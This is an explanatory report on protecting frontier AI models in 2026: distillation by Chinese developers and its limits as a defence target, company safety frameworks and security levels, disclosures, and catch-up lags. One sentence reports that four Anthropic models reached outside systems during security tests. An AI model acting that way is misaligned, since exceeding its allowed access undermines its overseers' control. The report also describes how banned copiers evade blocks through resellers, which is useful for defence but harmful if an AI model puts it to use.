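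A congressional report followed on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China had spent seven months investigating why American businesses use Chinese open-weight models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms were helping to supply the data. The investigation drew on the September advisory, so its conclusion is not fully independent confirmation.

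### Defences and what they cost

Account checks are the most obvious defence. Anthropic has tightened them for educational, security research and startup accounts, which fraudulent users exploited most. Legitimate students and small companies now face stricter checks too.

Even an accurate detector of fraudulent accounts can flag many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 50,000 honest ones. The provider could investigate each case before acting, but that takes staff and time, and the copying would continue meanwhile.

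Blocking an account may not help for long. Just Security notes that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Chinese customers can buy access from resellers called transfer stations, which mix their requests with ordinary traffic. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another service, CloseAI, lists the cost of getting banned among its normal business expenses.

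Usage limits have the same problem. Lambert estimates that a typical dataset for this kind of training has around a million prompts. If a provider allowed each account 500 requests a day, one account would need about five and a half years to collect a million answers, but 20,000 accounts would need only 50 each. A stricter limit would inconvenience programmers whose AI agents make hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

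Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful to anyone trying to copy the model. It also makes them harder for customers to check, especially when the model reaches a surprising conclusion after a long calculation.

The three agencies recommend that providers give suspected copiers subtly altered answers, to make the data they collect less useful. This is risky if the provider suspects the wrong person. An innocent customer might put slightly worse code into a product without knowing anything was wrong, whereas a customer whose account was blocked would know and could complain.

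A provider can also watermark its text by making the model favour certain words in a pattern that only the provider can recognise. A student model that trains on enough of the text may pick up the same preferences, which could help prove copying. Watermarks don't prevent copying, though, and a rival can weaken them by having another model reword the answers. They also work less well on code, where the model often has little choice of next token, and coding is one of the skills the campaigns targeted most.

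The surest defence is to let fewer people use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but the company loses sales and legitimate customers go without the model. Despite the restrictions, a handful of outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos through a contractor's account.

Companies could detect more copying by sharing information, but they face legal and commercial obstacles. Amazon, for instance, offers Claude through its cloud service and promises customers that it won't share their prompts or answers with the model's developer. A copier who divides requests between several services may therefore not stand out on any of them. CNAS wants the government to clarify that companies may exchange signs of copying without breaking competition or privacy law. OpenAI has already shared information about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum.

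None of this can fully prevent copying of a product that the public can use. An answer that helps an honest customer is also a useful training example, and the provider cannot control where it goes once the customer has it. Customers can publish their conversations or sell them to somebody the provider has banned. A rival can also distil a copy instead of the original. If one Chinese company trains an open-weight model on Claude's answers to give it a skill, and then releases that model, its competitors can distil the skill from it without using Claude.

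Providers can still make copying slower and more expensive. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects improving detection to hurt companies that depend on distillation. Lawfare doubted that the administration's plan would frighten Chinese developers.

### How much does distillation contribute?

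The three agencies say that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategies. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reported both views in an investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

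Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitment. Fudan University (2026) also describes distillation as a widely accepted industry practice. The technique is widely accepted, but that does not answer the complaint about fake accounts, which American developers do not need when they distil their own models.

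The agencies publicly cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as their reason for calling distillation the core. CNAS similarly argues that distilling without benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error" for companies in such a competitive market. This is good evidence that the companies expected to gain something, but much weaker evidence of how much they gained. A company might spend heavily on copied data because it makes the whole model much better, or because it is cheaper than hiring experts to write the same examples.

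Logs also include some exchanges that may never have contributed to training. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development. A developer might also send a million prompts to a competitor's model and train on only the best tenth of the answers, or use the answers just to compare the two models. Logs omit copying that the provider didn't detect and transcripts bought from others. The number of exchanges could therefore overstate or understate how much copied text was used to train the student model.

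Published papers help with this because researchers describe in them what they trained. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers later used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. An earlier Reuters review, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found Chinese military researchers training domestic systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

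These papers show that copying was widespread and that fairly small collections of answers were useful, but not how much of a leading commercial model came from an American teacher model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on whoever was ahead.

Lambert's technical objection is that distillation gives a model a start in a new subject, but most of the work comes afterwards, when developers produce and filter more data and then improve the model through extensive reinforcement learning. As that later work has grown, the share of a model's ability that comes directly from copied answers has probably shrunk. He also finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, because its answers can be hard to fit into another company's training. He dismisses the idea that Chinese companies gain much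 by using a top model as a grader during reinforcement learning, because he considers this too expensive for the benefit. CNAS takes grading more seriously, especially on hard tasks where a weaker model could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

Properly measuring how much the copied answers help would require training the same model twice, once with them and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders lack the Chinese companies' starting models, their data and the copied answers, and that each attempt at full scale could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI ran smaller experiments and found that distillation meaningfully improved models on particular tests. This supports the view that distillation helps, but the effect may be quite different for a small model with little other training than for a large one that has already had a lot.

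Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on some tests of abstract reasoning. Distillation could explain this if practical skills are easier to copy. But a company with limited computing power might also concentrate on science and programming because customers pay for them. That would produce the same test results, so comparing finished models doesn't show whether distillation is the cause either.

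There is strong evidence that Chinese companies have copied from American models on a large scale and find it useful. The public evidence does not support the agencies' stronger claim that copying is the core of what these companies do, though classified evidence might. Toner had no doubt that the copying was happening, but thought it was probably not even the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

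## What AI companies disclose about their own security

AI companies are the main public source of information about their own defences. After an international summit on AI in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, documents that set out the dangers a company watches for and the precautions it will take, including how it protects model weights. Publishing these promises doesn't prove that a company keeps them, but a framework can still show which attackers the company isn't trying to stop.

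### Which attackers each company promises to stop

The table covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Anthropic's version dates from July 2026 and the others from 2025.

| Company | Attackers it aims to stop | Models covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
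| Anthropic | Criminals, corporate spies, untargeted state campaigns, and insiders without access to systems that process weights | Those that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Executives and the board, with outside review of some reports |
| OpenAI | No particular class | Those it rates "High" for a dangerous ability, such as hacking | An internal safety group, and outside auditors for security |
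| Google DeepMind | Those that RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 would stop, depending on the model | SL2 for help with weapons or hacking, SL3 or SL4 for speeding up or automating AI research | Internal councils |
| Meta | No particular class | Those it rates high or critical risk | Senior leaders |
| xAI | Motivated attackers who do not work for a state | Its critical model information | Internal staff responsible for each risk |

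None of the five companies promises to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. xAI's promise is the easiest to understand, but it doesn't cover attacks by any government. Google DeepMind uses an outside security scale, which would help an auditor, but the level it commits to, SL2, isn't meant to stop insiders. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. OpenAI lists sensible practices without saying which attackers they should stop. Any of these companies may do more than it promises, so the table shows minimum commitments rather than actual security.

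### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) includes measures to make a model harder to misuse and to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic first applied both sets of measures to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The security standard covered criminal gangs, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover a state that develops a new attack specifically against Anthropic. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, the policy's term for anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore covered attempted theft by a salesperson, but not by an engineer who worked on the machines that held the weights.

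Anthropic had narrowed the standard shortly before using it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Opus 4. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's record of changes to it (Anthropic, 2026). The company called the change a minor revision. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have doubted whether it met the older wording, though it could also have been clarifying an ambiguous footnote.

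One can reasonably defend such a limited standard. Anthropic introduced it mainly because a model might help an amateur build a biological weapon. A foreign intelligence service that stole the model would be unlikely to hand it to an amateur, and a state that wanted such weapons would already have scientists. This argument weakens as models become useful for military hacking or for building the next generation of AI.

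The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company fell short even of the narrower standard. Anthropic promised to stop corporate spies, and the post points out that this includes any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies run Claude in their own data centres, and whoever operates a server can open it. The objection is fair, although it doesn't show that any of them has tried to steal weights. A company that tried would risk a lawsuit and the loss of a valuable business relationship.

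In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. Employees would have no permanent high-level access to weights. Anyone who needed that access would give a reason, get another employee's approval and confirm the request with a physical security device. Anthropic would also plant fake weight files on its network. Nobody would have a legitimate reason to open one, so any attempt would be a strong sign of an intruder. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold weights, an early version of the caps in the draft SL5 Standard.

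### What the 2026 versions changed

Anthropic's first policy was stricter in principle. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment in February with two lists, one of its own plans and one of recommendations for the industry. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

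In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic thinks that once models can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, developers will probably need security roughly in line with SL4. They should also be able to withstand malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plans for that stage are less definite: ambitious security research projects, and complete logs of important development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. It says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. The main exception is that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risks are contained.

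The company also stopped defining future safety levels by fixed lists of controls, which it had found too rigid. It now says a developer should make a convincing argument that attackers would not succeed. This lets the defences change as attacks do, but outsiders find it harder to judge an argument's strength than to check a specific control, such as whether two people approved a request.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this structure and commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It also keeps a recommendation that developers under a credible shared safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. This would save them money because they would need to guard only against outsiders. The recommendation makes sense if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, but a company that follows every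 safety rule could still want to steal a competitor's product.

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its policy's research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research. By Anthropic's own recommendation, a developer in that position would probably need security close to SL4, but the policy does not commit the company to that level.

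Crossing the threshold brings more outside review. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers models above the threshold and leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment publicly on the report's reasoning and on what Anthropic removed. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures. Neither review has to include an attempt to break into Anthropic's systems.

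### Outside estimates of current security

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means companies could make up much of their shortfall without inventing new practices.

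These scores cover risk management as a whole, from identifying dangers to governing the company. Protecting weights is only one part, so Anthropic's 34% is not a measure of its security alone. Stelling and colleagues also assessed companies' documents rather than their practices, so a company with strong defences and a vague document would score badly. The evaluation is more useful as a warning about vague promises. Many companies said they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The evaluation also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

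The best-known estimate of actual security comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force. In a talk published on 30 May 2025 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*), she estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. A few might have started on parts of SL4, while others seemed much less secure. She said that this was her own estimate and that no company stated its level publicly.

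Her work with these companies gives her better information than most outsiders have. But she published no list of companies, scoring method or test results, and she advocates stronger security. The estimate is 18 months old, and since then the companies have spent heavily on security and attackers have gained much better AI tools. It is reasonable evidence that a typical frontier company in mid-2025 was not ready for an attack by a determined state, but weak evidence about any particular company today.

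### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its main risks and can be held liable for misleading investors, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate in its filing than in a blog post. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion.

Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company lists cyber threats among the risks it connects with China (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). It also admits that four of its models reached outside systems during security tests (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training*) and that it postponed training a new model to better protect model weights from theft (EconoTimes,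 2026, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*).

The risk factors in a company's securities filings are a poor guide to what has already happened, because lawyers write them to cover everything that might happen. In 2024 the US securities regulator fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of intrusions connected to the SolarWinds attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate. He thinks Anthropic's filing downplays both the dangers of AI and how much the company would sacrifice for safety, perhaps to look like a normal business.

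Anthropic gives more detail about particular incidents in its risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the August 2026 report. A few contractors at companies that label training data had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to the restricted Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. It said nobody took model weights or customer data.

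This appears to be the incident that Bloomberg reported in April from an unnamed source. If so, Anthropic took about four months to publish an account, but it confirmed the main point, that people outside the approved group had used the model. The account also suggests that the company did not find the problem itself but responded quickly once it knew.

### The training delay and the cost of security

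In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei refers to improving "the security guarding its model weights" but does not explicitly mention theft. He said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay.

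The October filing had already disclosed to investors a delay of more than a month, giving theft of the weights as the reason. This was probably the same delay, although the public descriptions don't confirm it. If so, Anthropic had concluded before late October that its security was not good enough for the next model.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to other work, including alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic also plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses new frontier models to help train their successors.

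Outsiders can't easily measure what Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished training other models and would use the time to refine them. The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The estimate may be so low partly because smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

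Six weeks is about 12% of a year, close to the 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner thought worth accepting for better security. A company that postpones one training run to improve its defences can then return to full speed, but requiring researchers to get approval every time they want to see a colleague's results slows their work for as long as the rule lasts.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes typically do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She added that government clearances would take too long, that a high proportion of technical staff are not US citizens, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart wants stronger security, so her objections are more persuasive than the same complaints from a company trying to avoid it. They are still judgements, though, and no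 AI company appears to have published a comparison of its research speed before and after introducing strict internal barriers.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised copying or changes by insiders or outsiders. The law does not set a security level, so a company could describe weak protection and still comply. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but they consider it unclear what would count as a violation.

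New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law sets the same revenue threshold as California's and also requires developers to publish a framework. A developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves a large gap because it includes the theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best unreleased model and secretly used it for research, that alone would not be reportable under this part of the law, even if the company knew what had happened. Companies must describe how they protect their weights, but this duty does not cover algorithmic secrets.

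Securities rules may force more disclosure. Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The theft of a frontier model's weights would very likely be material. But the company first has to discover the theft, and the government can delay disclosure for national security reasons. Privately held developers do not have this duty.

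California also lets companies remove details that would reveal trade secrets or weaken their security, as long as they give the reason where possible and keep the full text for five years. The public versions can contain little detail. Anthropic's risk report from early 2026 was more than 100 pages long, but only about two pages covered the security of model weights, and even the title of one appendix was redacted.

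To judge a company's claim that its weights are safe, an outsider would want details that an attacker would also want, such as how many people can read the weights, how far back the logs go, how quickly data can leave and how often hired testers have broken in. A company can partly resolve this conflict by letting a trusted outsider inspect the details and publish only a verdict, but two disputes in autumn 2026 showed how difficult that is.

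### METR's redacted evidence

On 5 November, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had given METR internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

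Anthropic has a plausible reason for not publishing the evidence. Competitors who saw a chart showing that one method had sharply improved a model would know where to concentrate their effort, even without an explanation of the method. If the worry is that AI is advancing too fast to control, publishing such a chart could make the problem worse. METR had also seen the evidence, so the company was not hiding it from everyone.

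Readers, however, have to accept METR's conclusion without checking much of the reasoning, and Anthropic, which benefits from secrecy, decided what to remove. Amodei had acknowledged this problem in September. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is good evidence that an outsider with access can find errors in a company's own report.

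Such access is itself a security risk, because each evaluator is one more person who could leak something important. Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture working inside the company with access similar to an employee's, according to Johnson. A company can lower this risk by showing evaluators results and letting them run models without giving them weights or training code, but they may then miss problems that only the weights or code would reveal.

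### OpenAI's dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

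Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI had talked about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have permission to work with an outside evaluator but not to send it a particular document or use a personal messaging app. If a company ignored such a breach because the motive was good, it would find it hard to enforce the rule against someone with a bad motive. But a company could also enforce the rule selectively against staff whose findings were inconvenient. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the three shared, how they shared it and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same behaviour before. OpenAI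 presumably wants to keep what they shared secret.

California's whistleblower law protects safety staff at AI companies who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. A researcher who wants to share information with an evaluator therefore depends largely on the employer's permission. A written agreement on what evaluators may receive, and through which channels, would protect both sides better than a dispute afterwards.

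## How quickly rivals catch up

Outsiders can rarely inspect an AI company's defences, but they can see how long rivals take to match its products. This lag is an indirect measure of secrecy. If rivals match an advance within weeks, secrecy did little to protect the company's lead. A long lag is harder to interpret, because rivals may know how to match the advance but lack the chips to do it.

### Industrial secrets before AI

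*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, a 1985 paper by the economist Edwin Mansfield, surveyed 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries. It found that, on average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what the product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

The information spread through employees who changed jobs, conversations between engineers at different firms, professional meetings, suppliers and customers. Firms also read one another's patent applications and took products apart, and none of these methods requires a break-in.

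The firms were estimating what their rivals knew, so they probably missed some leaks. A rival may also know how a product works but be unable to make it. Still, a year is a useful benchmark, and it is a long time in AI. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average. At that rate, a secret kept for a year would last through about seven releases.

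Mansfield studied leaks of all kinds, but some of the best evidence on deliberate spying comes from East Germany. Its foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants in the West sent home. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) analyses the database's 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. Stasi staff had labelled each item with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM", which Glitz and Meyersson used to match about 80% of the items to 16 industrial sectors.

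For each sector, the researchers calculated total factor productivity, which is how much East and West Germany each produced from a given amount of labour and capital. They then tested whether the gap between the two countries narrowed more in sectors where the spies had recently sent more information. They accounted for how far behind each East German sector had started and for each country's own research, which they estimated roughly from patent applications.

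The spies might have concentrated on industries that were already improving for other reasons. To check, Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at information from informants who were in place at the start of the period, and at what happened when informants stopped reporting. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects. The stolen information also had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which suggests the results do not simply reflect a trend in West German industry.

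Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German industry was 40% as productive as West German industry, it would have been about 35% as productive without espionage. A 2017 draft of the paper estimated a smaller effect, so the exact figure depends on the method.

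Most of the benefit from the stolen information came from relatively few high-quality items, and the sectors closest to West Germany's technological frontier gained the most. This should worry AI companies because a thief may need only a handful of good documents, and the leading Chinese developers are already close enough to the AI frontier to use them.

But espionage was slow. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered manufacturing information, a chip and other technology between May and September 1988, 18 to 21 months later. Espionage also tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis considered the programme a failure because the secrecy needed to spy on high technology conflicts with the openness needed for good research. Glitz and Meyersson consider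 it a success on balance, but it did not let East Germany catch up. In electronics, the spies' main target, they estimated in a draft that the productivity gap was 416% in 1989 and would have been 562% without espionage.

### How large the gaps are now

Nobody outside the intelligence services has a similar database for AI, so researchers compare finished models instead. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

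The leading American companies are often only weeks apart. According to scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, 103 days after GPT-5's release. OpenAI narrowly passed Gemini 3 Pro 23 days later with GPT-5.2, Anthropic passed it after 79 days, and Meta after 141. The exact order is uncertain because the scores have margins of error of several points, larger than many of the differences between models' scores.

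GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, which is too soon for OpenAI to have studied Google's model, copied its methods and trained a new one. OpenAI was almost certainly already building GPT-5.2 when Gemini 3 Pro was released. Very short lags are therefore better evidence of parallel work than of fast copying, although the companies could have learned from each other earlier.

Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch found that they lagged by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted the days since the last date on which no model was significantly better.

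Epoch was generous about what counted as catching up. It resampled the test results many times, recalculated the scores, and treated an open-weight model as level with an earlier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required a higher best-estimate score instead, the average lag would have been six months. Epoch says the true gap may be larger still, partly because companies don't always release their best models.

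This method also gives a shorter lag than measuring how long open-weight models take to match a particular advance. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had been the first model to score clearly above that, five months earlier, so the lag was five months by the stricter version of Epoch's method. But Kimi K2.6 was also the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. The eight months are a better measure of how long OpenAI's advance remained exclusive to companies with closed models.

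Epoch AI used a similar method to compare American and Chinese models, but treated two models as equal if they were within one point. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The shortest gap was four months and the longest was 14, the time it took a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is largely the same gap as the previous one, measured over a longer period.

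Measuring a lead from release dates leaves out the time a company keeps a finished model to itself. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. Measured from the end of training, OpenAI's lead over Chinese developers lasted about 21 months, unless those developers were also holding back a better model.

Other testers have found similar or somewhat longer lags. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Estimates vary with the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at four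 to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on tests they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch's average for open-weight models rose from three months in an October 2025 study to four in May 2026. But Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open-weight models need to catch up has halved with each generation, from 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model to 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current generation. The trend looks weaker if GPT-5.2 is used instead, since it scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests and open-weight models took six months to match it. They also prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

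The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trailed in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier evaluations. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China warn that people can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could write complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. That finding is serious, but a five-month gap is only slightly shorter than a six-month lead.

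By some measures, American and Chinese AI models look almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. That figure does not show how long the gap would take to close, because 2.7% might be a month's progress if scores rise quickly or a year's if they rise slowly.

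### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of an AI secret becoming common knowledge began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more time to think. The company did not publish the training recipe and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

Competitors already had some clues. Cloutier and colleagues cite an OpenAI paper on rewarding individual steps in a solution and the company's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for AI that plans ahead in games. They say that by the middle of 2024, every major AI company was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer.

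DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. It published the weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The paper describes an initial experiment, R1-Zero, which started from V3, DeepSeek's existing language model. DeepSeek gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded correct answers and a tidy format, without first showing the model any worked solutions.

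The model attempted each problem several times, and training made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on its advantage:

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right four times. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model learns from these scores which kinds of reasoning lead to correct answers, so nobody has to write out the reasoning.

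R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% during this training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning again. It used the improved model to help produce about 800,000 more examples, trained V3 on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

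DeepSeek published the method of comparing attempts, called GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. That is good evidence that it did not need to steal this method from OpenAI, but it doesn't show where the rest of R1 came from. American security agencies accuse DeepSeek of using American models' answers to train R1, and outsiders can't check because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. The company could have developed the main method itself and still saved time by copying examples.

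OpenAI's advantage lasted a little over four months if measured by when DeepSeek published a working method, but longer if measured by capability. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues used, R1 was still less capable than o1, and open-weight models closed that gap only in May 2025, when DeepSeek released an improved R1. By then any developer could read the method and download the weights. OpenAI's security could not have prevented this, because DeepSeek found a working method and published it, and no known breach at OpenAI was the cause.

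### Why a lag can't identify theft

Suppose two companies each take six months to match a competitor's advance. The first steals the method on the first day but has few chips, so it needs six months for experiments and training. The second takes four months to work out a similar method by itself, then trains its model in two because it has plenty of chips. An outsider couldn't tell from the six-month delay alone which company stole the method.

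Finding out which route a company took requires other evidence:

| How the rival caught up | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|
| It read a paper or studied an open-weight model | The publication is older than the rival's work |
| It hired somebody with relevant experience | Employment records and the person's work at the new company |
| It distilled the leader's model | The leader's access logs, or similar habits in the two models' answers |
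| It found the method independently | Dated records of experiments, including failed ones |
| It broke in or recruited an insider | Traces of an intruder, or the leader's files on the rival's computers |

Much of this evidence is inside the rival company, but a distilled model's similarity to its teacher is visible from outside. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that people could already sometimes recognise distillation from a model's mannerisms, and that he hoped researchers would develop a statistical test for it. Such a test would not detect a stolen training method.

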